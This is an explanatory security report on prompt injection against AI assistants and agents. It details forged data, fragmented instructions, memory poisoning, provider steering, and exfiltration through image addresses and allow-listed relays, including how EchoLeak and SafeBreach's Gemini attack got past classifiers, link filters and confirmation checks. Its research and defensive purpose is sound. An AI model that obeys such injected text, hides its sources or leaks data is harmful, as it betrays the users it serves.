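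In another demonstration, a stranger posted a comment on a software project that included text made to look like a separate comment from a maintainer, with a command to run. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI accepted the fake comment as the maintainer's advice. They asked for approval, but their explanations attributed the command to the maintainer, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

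To compare forged data with injected instructions, Choi and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, a public test environment that measures how often agents are hijacked and how many ordinary tasks they complete. Injected instructions succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 0.2 percent of 935 cases, while forged data succeeded in 49.1 percent of 108 cases. A detector built to find injected instructions flagged 326 of the 935 injected instructions and none of the 108 forgeries.

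A reviewer who searches only for suspicious commands will miss attacks that look like ordinary data. For each field an outsider can write to, the reviewer should also ask what the agent would do if the content were false or imitated another field. The reviewer should pay particular attention to decisions that depend on who wrote something, which button is which, or whether a check has already taken place.

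Unpredictable labels help in some cases. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser resisted the button attack because it gave page elements random identifiers, which an attacker writing a product review cannot guess. Adding random codes to field names cut the success rate of forged data in the AgentDojo tests from 49.1 to 28.7 percent. The codes did not stop attacks that added a whole false entry to a list, such as an extra payment that the agent then included in a total.

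### Instructions in pieces

An attack that does contain an instruction can still spread the harmful request across more than one place. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) split requests into two fragments and placed them in long filler text. In a separate cue, they told the agent to find the labelled passages, combine them and act on the result. The cue named no file, recipient or tool.

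The researchers tested seven models on tasks involving email, GitHub and the workplace chat service Slack. They tested each model on 81 combinations of an ordinary task and an attacker's goal, such as stealing or deleting data. For each combination, an automated search could run the target agent up to 129 times, using one model to judge each attempt and another to revise the attack's wording. The search simulates an adaptive attacker who can test attacks on a copy of the target.

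With 8,000 tokens of filler, the fragments succeeded 61.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 32.8 percent for complete instructions refined by the same kind of search. Without the search, fragments in long text succeeded only 5.1 percent of the time. On four models tested further, fragments never succeeded without filler but succeeded 75.3 percent of the time with it, compared with 25.3 percent for complete instructions in the same amount of filler.

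The attacks succeeded 8.6 percent of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant model tested, and 14.8 percent of the time with 16,000 tokens of filler. Complete instructions had succeeded against it only 1.2 percent of the time, so a model's low failure rate on explicit requests may overstate its resistance.

Lee and colleagues also put the two fragments in separate tool results, repeated them, and added a short text encouraging the agent to remember related information. With 8,000 tokens of filler, the attack's average success rate was 40.7 percent, though it never worked on GPT-5.6-Luna. A reviewer who checks each email or file on its own could easily miss such an attack, so the review has to cover everything that enters the context during a task. The added text may be the easiest part to recognise, since ordinary correspondence rarely includes a request to collect labelled passages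 and carry out the result.

### Instructions planted in memory

*MemoryDojo* (2026) uses a formula to describe how planted text returns in a later session. Let M_t be the contents of memory after session t, and x_t the user's request in session t. Before a session begins, the system retrieves

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

where ρ is the method it uses to select memories. If the assistant reads a hostile email in session 3 and stores part of it, that text becomes part of M_3. It can return in any later session in which ρ selects it, even if the user has deleted the email.

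Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, used a delayed attack to steal private data from a simulated mail assistant. One email planted text in the assistant's memory, where it had no effect until the user raised a sensitive subject (money, health, law, tax or identity). The assistant then emailed the user's message to the attacker. An attack counted as successful only if that email included all the personal details in the user's message. The attack requires lasting memory, a tool that reads outside content and a tool that can send data. Calendar invitations can carry similar delayed triggers into household assistants.

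The researchers refined their emails by automated search and then tested them on new cases. These are the success rates when 100 harmless sessions separated the email from the sensitive conversation:

| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| List of facts that the assistant updates with a tool | 85% | 15% |
| Facts that a separate model extracts from each exchange | 80% | 85% |
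| Searchable excerpts from past conversations | 85% | 80% |
| Recent conversation history kept in the context | 100% | 60% |

Emails developed against GPT-5-mini also worked unchanged on the larger GPT-5 in 70 percent of cases with searchable excerpts and in 0 to 35 percent of cases with the other types.

Stored text is dangerous partly because the application inserts memories among the developer's instructions, which models learn to trust more than tool results. By then, nothing may show that the text came from a stranger's email. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning, and that storing and retrieving memories eagerly, which helps agents with long tasks, gives attackers more openings. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that checks on text entering memory are much less effective against anything subtler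 than direct corruption, such as memories that become harmful only in combination or in a particular context.

Das and colleagues tested four restrictions on the memory system:

- Storing only what the user typed cut the success rate to 10 percent or less. The assistant then often forgot its own earlier suggestions. This restriction does not work for a list that the assistant updates itself, because a hostile email can trigger the update.
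- Storing nothing from a session in which the assistant had read the inbox cut the rate to 5 percent or less, but also lost useful details from genuine mail.
- Limiting each memory to 80 characters was less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro with a list of facts still fell for 85 percent of the attacks.
- Labelling memories from such sessions as untrusted, and blocking outgoing mail whenever the assistant had retrieved one or read the inbox, stopped every attack. It also stopped the assistant from reading a message and answering it without the user's help.

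To check a system's memory, the reviewer first needs to find out what it stores, where each entry came from and whether the user can inspect it. Users can easily read a memory stored as a list of facts, but they may not be able to see one stored as a searchable index. A simple test is to put a harmless, distinctive sentence in an email, let the assistant read the email, and see whether the sentence influences a new session.

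### When the provider is the attacker

The attacker may also be a company whose text the assistant has good reason to read. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied proactive agents, which offer suggestions without being asked. In their experiment, a provider controlled only the text attached to its own product and knew nothing about the user. The text instructed the agent to focus on that product, relate it to the user's circumstances and offer help with the next steps. The agent added the personal details from records it was allowed to read.

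GPT-5 was the assistant, and six model configurations, one of them also GPT-5, played the users. Each user could choose one of three products or none. The share who accepted the provider's product rose by 77.4 percentage points in the first test environment, from 9.5 to 86.9 percent. It rose by 47.0 points in the second and 33.7 in the third. Relating the product to the user's needs was particularly effective. With GPT-5 as the user in the first environment, acceptance was 43.8 percent with directions to promote the product and 79.9 percent with added directions to relate it to the user's needs.

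The products always met the user's basic requirements, although some were worse than their rivals. Every proposal that described the wrong configuration for the user failed when the researchers replayed it, however detailed it was. All the users were simulated, so the size of the effect on real people is unknown.

An assessment that looks only for stolen data and unauthorised actions would miss this attack, because the provider receives no private information, the agent stays within its permissions, and every claim about the product may be true. A reviewer can test for it by running the same request several times with the provider's own text and several times with a neutral list of the product's features. If the family's assistant keeps recommending a maintenance contract with the provider's text and never does with the neutral list, the boiler company is shaping its advice.

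## Closing the ways data gets out

Some hostile text will get past any check on the inputs, so the next step is to find every way data could leave the system. Willison thinks the way out is generally the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove, but it is also easy to leave one open by accident. Microsoft, Salesforce and Anthropic have all shipped assistants with rules about where data may go, and researchers got around each set of rules by using something it allowed.

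### How an image address carries data

The best-known channel is an image, as in the Superhuman attack. Many assistants write their answers in Markdown, a notation that marks formatting with ordinary characters, and the application turns this into a formatted page. To include an image, the model only has to write its web address. The theft then takes four steps:

1. The injected instructions get the model to pick out some private data and add it to the end of an address on the attacker's server.
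2. The model writes that address into its answer as the source of an image.
3. The application displays the answer, and the user's browser requests the image.
4. The attacker's server logs the full address of the request, as web servers normally do, and the attacker reads the data in the log.

The data reaches the server before the server replies, so the image it sends back doesn't matter. In a demonstration against Superhuman Go, a sister product of the mail program, PromptArmor's server sent back a single grey pixel.

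In an article on its defences, Microsoft (2025) also lists clickable links and tools that send data as ways for data to get out. It includes a less obvious channel too: an attacker who can observe whether the model has called a particular tool learns one bit of information. Links sometimes leak data without a click, because many chat programs fetch a linked page to show a preview.

A list of exits therefore has to include every place where the application displays the model's text and every tool that sends something. In its advice on Notion's assistant, for example, PromptArmor treats the pages the assistant creates and the emails it drafts as separate places to block images.

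### EchoLeak: four safeguards and one email

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats and placing relevant passages in its context. Although only employees can use Copilot, outsiders can add text to what it searches by emailing an employee. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that an attacker could steal data from Copilot's context by sending a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The attack was zero-click, meaning the victim didn't have to open a link or do anything else beyond using Copilot as usual.

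The email first had to reach the context, and *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the researchers arranged this. Search systems of this kind usually cut a long text into pieces and compare each piece with the user's question. The researchers wrote a long email with sections on common office subjects, such as leave of absence, and repeated the same instructions in each section. A question on any of those subjects could then bring the email into the context. The instructions were to pick out the most sensitive item in the context, so the attacker did not need to know in advance what there was to steal.

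Copilot's first safeguard was a classifier, a separate model that scans incoming text for injected instructions. The researchers got past it by addressing their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI or an assistant. Such a message is hard to tell from normal business mail, which is full of instructions.

The second safeguard removed external links and images from Copilot's answers. The filter recognised the usual Markdown link, in which the address directly follows the link's text, but missed a form in which the text refers to an address given elsewhere in the answer. This gap allowed an attack that needed one click. The same notation works for images, which load without a click.

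At this point the browser blocked the image because of a content security policy, a list of the domains from which a web page allows the browser to load images and other material. Copilot's list consisted mostly of Microsoft's own domains. The researchers searched it for a service that would fetch another address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, but the victim had to accept an invitation first. Another, in Teams, did not require this. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy permitted, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address. A content security policy limits which servers the browser connects to, but does not control what those servers do next.

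Copilot's source citations were the last safeguard, because they could have led the victim to the strange email. The attacker wrote in the email that nobody should refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June, so customers had nothing to install. It found no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Little is publicly known about what it changed. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, report that Copilot now strips this second form of link, and embedded images, from outside content before using it. They also mention new options for keeping external mail out of Copilot's context in some situations, which would stop the attack earlier but make Copilot miss useful messages. They relied on published material and did not reproduce the attack or test any defence.

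That July, Microsoft wrote that it prefers deterministic defences, design choices that guarantee a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. After an earlier report, it had blocked the image channel and certain untrusted links this way. It said it looks for variants of every flaw reported to it.

A variant still appeared the following year. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that began when the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own site. The link contained a search query, which Copilot followed as instructions. Copilot was supposed to make any image in its answer harmless by displaying the image's code as plain text, but it did this only after the answer was complete. By then the browser, which displayed the answer as it arrived, had already requested the image. The request went to Bing's search-by-image service, which fetches any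 image address it receives and so passed the data in the address to the attacker.

Bing's domain was already on the list of permitted domains that Ravia published in 2025. After the Teams case, anyone who checked the whole list for services that fetch other addresses could have found it. Varonis recommends this check, along with cleaning the model's output as it is displayed. Microsoft has fixed SearchLeak too, and The Hacker News (2026) notes that Varonis demonstrated the attack but reported no real-world use of it.

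### Trusted destinations that strangers can use

An allow-list can also fail without any such relay. The content security policy for Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for building agents that work with customer records, still allowed a domain whose registration had expired. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the domain was on sale for as little as $5. Researchers at Noma Security registered it and called the resulting attack ForcedLeak.

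Researchers submitted instructions to a Salesforce AI agent through a web form that companies use to collect sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, it put customers' email addresses into an image URL on a domain the researchers had recently acquired. Salesforce took the domain back, corrected its policy, and began checking URLs in its agents' output against a list of trusted ones.

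Superhuman's policy allowed images from the Google Docs domain, which Google still owns. But Google Forms uses the same domain, and anyone can create a form there. A form's creator can also put an answer in a web address, so that opening the address submits the answer. PromptArmor's injected instructions used such an address as the source of the image, so the victim's browser submitted the mail to PromptArmor's form when it loaded the image.

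In April 2026 PromptArmor reported the same route to OpenAI, whose Codex agent had recently expanded from programming to office work and could sort a user's email. OpenAI has since closed it, according to PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*. Google's programming tool Antigravity was even easier to attack because its default allow-list included a public service that records any request sent to it, as Willison noted in November 2025.

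Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday office tasks, runs code in an isolated virtual machine that can contact very few outside addresses. One of them is Anthropic's programming interface, which other software uses to access Claude. It stores each uploaded file in the account whose key comes with the request. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the injected instructions included the attacker's key, and Cowork uploaded the victim's loan estimate to the attacker's account without asking for approval.

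PromptArmor showed this with Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but the stronger Opus 4.5 also uploaded customer records in a different scenario. Johann Rehberger had already found the weakness in Claude's chat application in 2025 and described it in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. PromptArmor writes that Anthropic acknowledged that report without fixing the problem. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic was updating the virtual machine after the Cowork demonstration. Domain rules cannot stop this attack while the agent needs the same domain for legitimate work. The application would also have to check whose account a request uses, for instance by rejecting every key except the user's own.

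The person who keeps an allow-list has to check that the company behind each domain is honest and still owns it, that a stranger can't open an account, form or page there and read what arrives, and that no service on the domain will fetch or redirect to another address. A domain as large as Google's or Microsoft's will probably fail at least one of these checks, which is a good reason to list single addresses instead of whole domains.

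### A message to oneself

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across a company's Microsoft 365 data, is supposed to ask for permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026) found that it did not ask when the recipient was the user. These messages could leak data even though nobody else received them, because they could contain images from outside sites, which the mail or chat program requested when the user opened the message.

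The agent could also create download links that let anyone who has the link open a file without logging in. The injected instructions were to put these links in the image addresses, so an attacker could read the links in the server's log and download the files.

The attack worked in all five trials with automatic model selection, which switches between Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and the same text worked with Opus 4.7 alone. But the researchers made the attack easier by putting their instructions in a "skill", a file that explains to the agent how to do a task. The victim had found the skill online and installed it, and an agent has more reason to follow a skill than an email.

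Administrators can block downloads from chosen SharePoint sites, which makes the links useless. But people can then view those files only in a browser, and can't print them or open them in Word or Excel.

### Agents that open web addresses

An agent that can fetch web pages can leak data without the user's browser. The application's server requests whatever page the model specifies and sends any data in the address with the request. Content security policies do not prevent this because they only restrict the browser. PromptArmor also stole mail from Superhuman this way, without using Google Forms.

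Atlassian's Rovo, an agent for the company's project-management and documentation products, had the same flaw in 2026. It would open any address the model had composed. Administrators could turn off web search for the whole organisation, but PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* found that this left the tool for opening pages in place, so the attack still worked. Users who went back to the conversation saw ordinary suggestions for their project and no trace of the theft. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May and published it more than two months later, when Atlassian had stopped replying and Rovo was still vulnerable.

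Anthropic had thought about this channel much more carefully. Claude's tool for fetching pages, web_fetch, accepted only addresses that the user had typed or that came from a web search, and refused any that the model had put together itself. Ordinary code checked for an exact match, so an injected instruction could not override it. An instruction to add the user's secrets to an address and open it would fail.

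The tool was also allowed to open links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison (2026) reported how Ayush Paul had used this permission to extract personal data. Paul built a site whose first page had a link for each letter of the alphabet. Each link led to a page with another set of links, and so on. According to the site's instructions, an AI assistant had to identify its user by following the links letter by letter. Claude did so, and the sequence of requests in the server's log spelled out the user's name. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. To make the trap harder to find, he showed the instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude.

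Paul wrote in advance all the addresses that Claude opened in this attack. None contained private data, but Claude's choice of which to open revealed it. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and closed it by no longer letting the tool follow links from pages it had fetched. Developers building their own products on the tool should check whether the fix applies to them, because Anthropic's developer documentation has listed earlier fetch results among the permitted sources of addresses.

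### How much data fits through

Limits on the length or number of requests look like a cheap defence, and a short calculation shows what they can achieve. Base64, a common way of writing arbitrary data in characters that are safe in a web address, uses 64 different characters. Each one carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits. An address of 2,000 characters therefore holds

2,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 1,500 bytes,

or slightly less, because the attacker's domain takes up some of the space. That is about 250 words of English, so one image is enough for a typical email. A file of one megabyte would need almost 700 such addresses, which explains why an attacker after whole files prefers an upload or a download link.

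A 2025 version of Anthropic's fetch tool refused URLs longer than 250 characters. At six bits per character, a 250-character URL can still carry 187 bytes, which is more than enough for a bank account number or a password.

The alphabet pages have a much smaller capacity. If a page offers k links, the choice of one carries log₂ k bits, and n choices in a row carry

n × log₂ k bits.

With 26 links on a page, the choice of one carries about 4.7 bits, so a 12-letter name (about 56 bits) takes 12 requests. The attacker can reduce the number of requests by putting more links on each page. With 676 links, one for every pair of letters, the same name takes six requests. A six-digit security code has a million possible values, so two pages with 1,000 links each are enough to leak it, and a limit of five fetches per task would not prevent this.

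Even the one-bit channel on Microsoft's list, in which the attacker sees only whether the model called a tool, could convey that code in 20 steps. Each step gives the model another chance to refuse or make a mistake, so this attack will be less reliable than one that uses a single image, but Paul's demonstration shows that it can work. Small channels are enough to leak names, passwords and security codes, and a leaked password or download link may give the attacker access to the rest of the data.

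### Controls, from strongest to weakest

| Control | What it stops | What can still get out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outgoing requests | All automatic channels | Whatever the user copies or sends | No live web pages, no sending |
| Exact allow-list of addresses | Requests to any other address | Data sent to a listed service that strangers can read or that forwards requests | Someone has to maintain it, and unlisted sites fail |
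| Fetching only addresses the user supplied | Addresses composed by the model or an attacker | A little, through whether and when the model opens them | The agent can't follow links or do research alone |
| Blocking remote images | Leaks that happen when the user reads an answer or message | Data in links, fetched addresses and tool calls | No logos, charts or photographs from outside |
| Content security policy | Loading from unlisted domains by the browser | Requests made by servers, clicked links, relays on listed domains | Little for users, regular checking for the owner |

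The ranking assumes the owner applies each control to the whole system. A strict allow-list for the fetch tool can't stop data from leaving through an image in the answer, so most products need several of these controls.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting introduced in February 2026 for people at unusual risk, such as executives and security staff, comes close to the first row. It limits ChatGPT to stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. OpenAI disables some other features entirely where it can't give a comparable guarantee. Users have to look up this morning's prices, or any page that hasn't been stored, without the assistant.

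Allow-lists take up administrators' time. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, when Salesforce began to enforce its list on 8 September 2025, its customers had to enter every external domain their agents needed, or the agents would fail. PromptArmor advises them to add each address separately, to avoid wildcard entries that cover sites where outsiders can post, and to block images from a listed domain unless the agent needs to display them.

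The opposite approach, a block-list of known bad domains, is much weaker. Park notes in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III* that attackers can avoid a block-list by using well-known domains or ones they have broken into. They can also register a new domain, not yet on any list, for a few dollars.

Anthropic recommends against using its fetch tool where Claude processes untrusted input alongside sensitive data. Developers who can't keep the two apart can turn the tool off, restrict it to chosen domains or limit the number of requests, though a request limit does little to protect short secrets. A newer setting stops the tool from fetching web addresses that appear only in the results of the developer's own tools. This setting is worth using in a mail assistant, where a tool result may be a stranger's email.

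OpenAI described a looser rule for ChatGPT in January 2026. The agent may open an address without asking if an independent index of the public web already contains it. Such an address existed before the conversation, so the agent can't have written the user's data into it. The agent can still read most of the web, and the user sees a warning for any other address. By itself, this rule would not stop an attack like Paul's, because an attacker could publish the alphabet pages and wait for the index to record them.

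Blocking remote images probably gives the most protection for the least inconvenience of any measure on the list, since few people would miss them in an assistant's answers. Checkmarx, a security company, quotes Google as saying that Gemini identifies the addresses of external images and does not display them, so that the zero-click part of EchoLeak does not apply to it. Data can still get out through links, and through images in any other program that displays the assistant's output, as the Copilot Cowork case showed. A more selective approach would track private data through the program and stop only the requests that contain it, but this requires a different design for the whole application.

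The family could restrict the household assistant to a short allow-list of exact pages, such as the railway's timetable and the school's calendar, and block remote images in its answers and the messages it drafts. For open-ended research, they could use a second assistant with no access to their mail, their calendar or stored memories.

A reviewer can test most exits without writing an injection. Acting as the user, the reviewer asks the assistant to display an image from a server the reviewer controls, to open an address on that server ending in a made-up word, and to send a message containing such an image to the user's own inbox. If the made-up word appears in the server's log, that exit is open, whatever the settings page shows. The reviewer should check the log rather than the conversation, because Rovo's history showed nothing unusual and Copilot Cowork's activity display did not show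 the content of the message it had sent. The reviewer should repeat the test after each product update and with every relevant setting switched off, because switching off web search in Rovo left the page-opening tool running.

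## Assessing assistants that control home devices

Blocking the ways data can leave a system protects a family's letters, but it doesn't stop an attacker from switching on the boiler, because that doesn't require getting any data out. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) carried out probably the most detailed public assessment of this problem. They attacked three Google assistants: the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. They sent the attacks through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, which anyone who knows a person's email address can send. They also scored the risk of each attack with a method that works for other assistants.

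The study covers 14 attacks in five classes:

- Short-term context poisoning changes what the assistant tells the user during one conversation. The assistant may produce abuse, spam or a phishing link.
- Long-term memory poisoning spreads disinformation in later conversations too.
- Tool misuse turns a service against its own data, as when an invitation makes the calendar tool delete other events.
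- Automatic agent invocation crosses from one service to another, such as from the calendar to the controls of the house.
- Automatic app invocation makes the assistant open other apps on an Android phone, such as the browser or Zoom.

The evidence is stronger for some of the 14 than for others. For disinformation, the researchers relied on an earlier demonstration by Johann Rehberger, and they describe an email worm as something an attacker could build from their other attacks. They used only their own accounts and reported no success rates. The study therefore shows that attacks on the real products worked, but not how reliably.

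### From an invitation to an open window

The attack on a motorised window takes four steps:

1. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title.
2. The victim asks Gemini about the week's meetings. The calendar tool returns the list, and the hostile title enters the context with the others.
3. Gemini answers the question. The instructions tell it to do nothing else until the user makes an everyday reply, such as thanking it.
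4. The victim says "thanks", Gemini calls the home-control tool, and the window opens.

Gemini separates the calendar from home devices. One model, the orchestrator, responds to the user, plans the work and assigns parts of it to specialised agents, including one for Google Calendar and one for Google Home. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and each agent has a private context, so the calendar agent can't call the home agent. But the calendar agent's output, including meeting titles, goes back to the orchestrator, so an instruction hidden in a title can reach the model that starts the home agent.

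Google's safeguards also kept an injected instruction from triggering an unrelated agent immediately, according to SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), a later post from the security company where Yair works. Delaying the action until the user says "thanks" gets around this, because the orchestrator is then handling a new message, and calling the home agent in response to a user's message is normal. Rehberger had published this technique earlier, and Nassi and colleagues used it to reach devices in the house.

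A delayed trigger also makes the attack harder to trace. The victim has received a sensible answer and has no reason to connect the window with an invitation. In a log, the command to the window directly follows a message from the user, so a reviewer who finds an unexplained device command has to read everything that entered the conversation before it.

The attack depends on the invitation reaching the calendar. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded by email. The two stricter settings help against strangers, but the known-sender setting does not stop a former partner or a colleague, who may have more reason to locate someone or open a window. Google also warns that this setting may reveal to senders that they are not among the user's contacts, which could discourage people from choosing it. Calendar settings do not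 block attacks sent by email, which the researchers also used successfully.

### The phone as a connected device

The researchers switched on the lights and the boiler the same way they opened the window. On Android they could do more, because Gemini could open other apps. One invitation made it join a Zoom meeting, which streamed live video of the user to the attacker. Another made it open a web page on the researchers' server. The server recorded the phone's internet address, which gives a rough location, and the page started a file download.

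The researchers also used web addresses to steal the titles of six meetings and, in a similar attack, the subject of an email. A list of the connected devices in a house should include the phone that runs the assistant, since it has a camera, a microphone and access to location data.

### Scoring likelihood and impact

Nassi and colleagues adapted their scoring from ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for the cybersecurity of cars. They rate the likelihood of an attack by giving six factors a score from 0 to 3 and taking the mean:

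likelihood = (equipment + expertise + opportunity + knowledge + time + interaction) ÷ 6

A high score means the factor does little to hinder the attacker. The study's text gives the following scores for the opened window.

| Factor | What scores 3 | What scores 0 | Opened window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone | Tools that few attackers own, such as commercial spyware | 3 |
| Expertise | A layperson's | A team of data scientists | 2: a computing graduate's |
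| Window of opportunity | Any time | About once a year | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public information | How the assistant works internally | 2: the user's email address |
| Preparation time | Less than a day | Months | 3 |
| User interaction | None | Extensive, such as typing in personal details | 2: a routine question |

The total is 15 and the mean is 2.5, which counts as "very likely" (2.4 or above). The lower grades are "likely" (from 1.8), "moderately likely" (from 1.2), "unlikely" (from 0.6) and "very unlikely". If the victim's address is easy to find online, an assessor could reasonably give knowledge a 3, which would raise the mean to 2.67 but leave the grade unchanged.

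The researchers grade impact on a five-level scale, from negligible to critical, for each of four kinds of harm: financial, operational, safety and privacy. The overall impact is the worst of the four grades. A financial loss of $1,000 to $10,000 is severe, and a larger one is critical. They rate opening a window as minor for operations, because the user can close it again, and severe for safety, because a burglar could climb in. They rate it as critical for privacy, because someone could photograph the user at home.

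A matrix then combines likelihood and impact. The window attack is "very likely" and its impact is critical, so its risk is rated critical. An assessor who finds the photographer far-fetched would use the severe safety impact instead, which gives a "very high" risk. The table gives the study's ratings for this and other attacks, with its estimates of the risk once suitable defences are in place.

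| Attack | Worst harm | Risk | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the windows | Privacy, critical | Critical | Medium |
| Streaming video of the user | Privacy, critical | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing email | Privacy, critical | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing details of meetings | Privacy, severe | Very high | Medium |
| Switching on the boiler | Safety, moderate | High | Low |
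| Switching the lights | Safety, moderate | High | Low |
| Finding the user's location | Privacy, moderate | High | Low |
| Deleting calendar events | Operations, minor | Medium | Very low |

Nassi and colleagues report that 73 percent of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but their text lists ten of the 14 threats at that level, which is 71 percent. The higher figure apparently comes from their summary table, which has separate rows for the video attack by invitation and by email, making 11 out of 15. They also rate disinformation as a low risk, although they describe its impact as minor, which would make it a medium risk in their matrix. These errors hardly affect the result.

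In this score, "likely" reflects how easy an attack is, not how many people want to carry it out. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*, an August 2025 report on the study, describes such attacks as "exceedingly rare". An easy attack can still be rare, but it may not stay rare once somebody finds a way to profit from it.

Taking the mean can also hide a factor that makes an attack unlikely. An attack that requires equipment almost nobody has would score 0 for equipment, but if every other factor scored 3, the mean would still be 2.5 and the attack would count as "very likely". An assessor should look at the lowest factor as well as the mean. A one-point change in a single factor can also change the grade. If stricter calendar settings reduced the window of opportunity from 3 to 2, the mean for the attack that opens a window would fall to 2.33, and its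 risk would fall from critical to very high.

### Google's fixes, and how much they were worth

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement included with the study, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on its products. Google still gave the fixes high priority and deployed them before the study came out. Gemini began asking for explicit approval before risky operations, including some that control devices. Google also improved its detection of suspicious web addresses and added a classifier to filter out injected instructions. It then reran the researchers' attacks with many variations and reported that the defences worked.

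Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes these measures as part of a larger set of defenses. Google also trains the model on examples of attacks, surrounds outside content with reminders to stick to the user's task, and notifies users when it has blocked something. Google published no success rates from before and after the changes, so outsiders could not tell how much each layer contributed.

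The lower risks in the last column of the table are the researchers' own estimate, and they did not test it. They assumed a combination of five defences:

- keeping each agent's context separate;
- limiting how many tools one request can set off;
- checking inputs and outputs for telltale signs, such as the symbol that calls an agent;
- asking the user before acting on outside data;
- comparing what the assistant does with and without that data.

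They reasoned that with all five safeguards in place, an attacker would need doctoral-level expertise (1), a cluster of graphics processors (1), detailed knowledge of the safeguards (0) and months of preparation (0). Opportunity would stay at 3 and interaction at 2. The total of 7 gives a mean of 1.17, which only just counts as "unlikely". On this estimate, six of the 14 risks fall to medium, four to low and four to very low.

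Google's actual defences partly overlapped with these five, and one of the study's researchers soon got past Google's defences without using a cluster of processors.

### When "yes" approves something else

Yair then tested whether text in message notifications could do what the invitations had done. Gemini on Android can read out notifications, and anyone who can send the user a text or WhatsApp message can put words into a notification. The old delayed trigger no longer worked, and Gemini refused every attempt to make "yes" or "thanks" open a window.

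By trial and error, Yair worked out that the new safeguard was probably comparing the user's latest reply with the assistant's latest message. If Gemini had just asked whether to open the window, "yes" counted as approval. Yair therefore made Gemini include such a question in a form that the safeguard would register but the user would not take in, along with a harmless question that the user would naturally answer. The safeguard then counted the user's answer to the harmless question as approval for the other request.

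Voice assistants are particularly exposed to this. Gemini opens the microphone after asking a question, which encourages a reply. Someone who is driving hears the answer without looking at the screen. The attack again reached windows, lights and the boiler. It could also start a Zoom video stream, because Google's URL check approved a reputable domain without restricting where it redirected the phone. SafeBreach simulated the redirect on its own test device.

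The attack also had two lasting effects that the researchers in the first study had failed to produce. Gemini saved a false name for the user in its long-term memory and scheduled a task to read the user's recent messages every evening. The memory belongs to the user's account, so an entry planted through a phone could also affect Gemini on the user's tablet or speaker.

SafeBreach reported the findings on 17 August 2025. Google confirmed on 14 November that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks, and SafeBreach published its findings on 3 June 2026. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* adds that Google made the change on its servers and that the researchers found no evidence of real attacks. SafeBreach sells security testing, but Google's confirmation supports its account.

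Yair's attack shows how easily the earlier estimate of medium risk can change. On the study's scale, the attacker needs a laptop (3), a hacker's skills (2), the victim's phone number (2) and a routine interaction (2), and can choose any moment to attack (3). Even with a 0 for preparation time, the mean score is 2.0, or "likely". Combined with a critical impact, this makes the risk "very high".

The reported fix improves the recognition of hostile text but does not in itself change how the assistant treats a spoken "yes" as permission. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that Google now manages its rules on confirmation and tool chaining in a central policy engine, where it can change them faster than it can retrain a model.

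### Alexa+, Gemini for Home, Siri and Home Assistant

There appears to be no published demonstration from 2026 of prompt injection against Alexa+, Amazon's language-model assistant. *Can Your Amazon Alexa Devices Be Hacked?* (Loynds, 2026) found that most known attacks on Alexa devices need physical access or use flaws that Amazon has fixed. Amazon also ran simulated attacks on Alexa+ before its launch (The Register, *How Amazon red-teamed Alexa+ to keep your kids from ordering 50 pizzas*, 2025). But the product keeps gaining inputs and capabilities. In July 2026 Amazon announced Model Context Protocol connections and a wallet for voice purchases (iClarified, *Amazon Unveils AI-Powered Smart Home Toolkit, MCP Integrations for Alexa+*, 2026). Tool descriptions from outside suppliers need the same vetting in Alexa+ as in an office agent.

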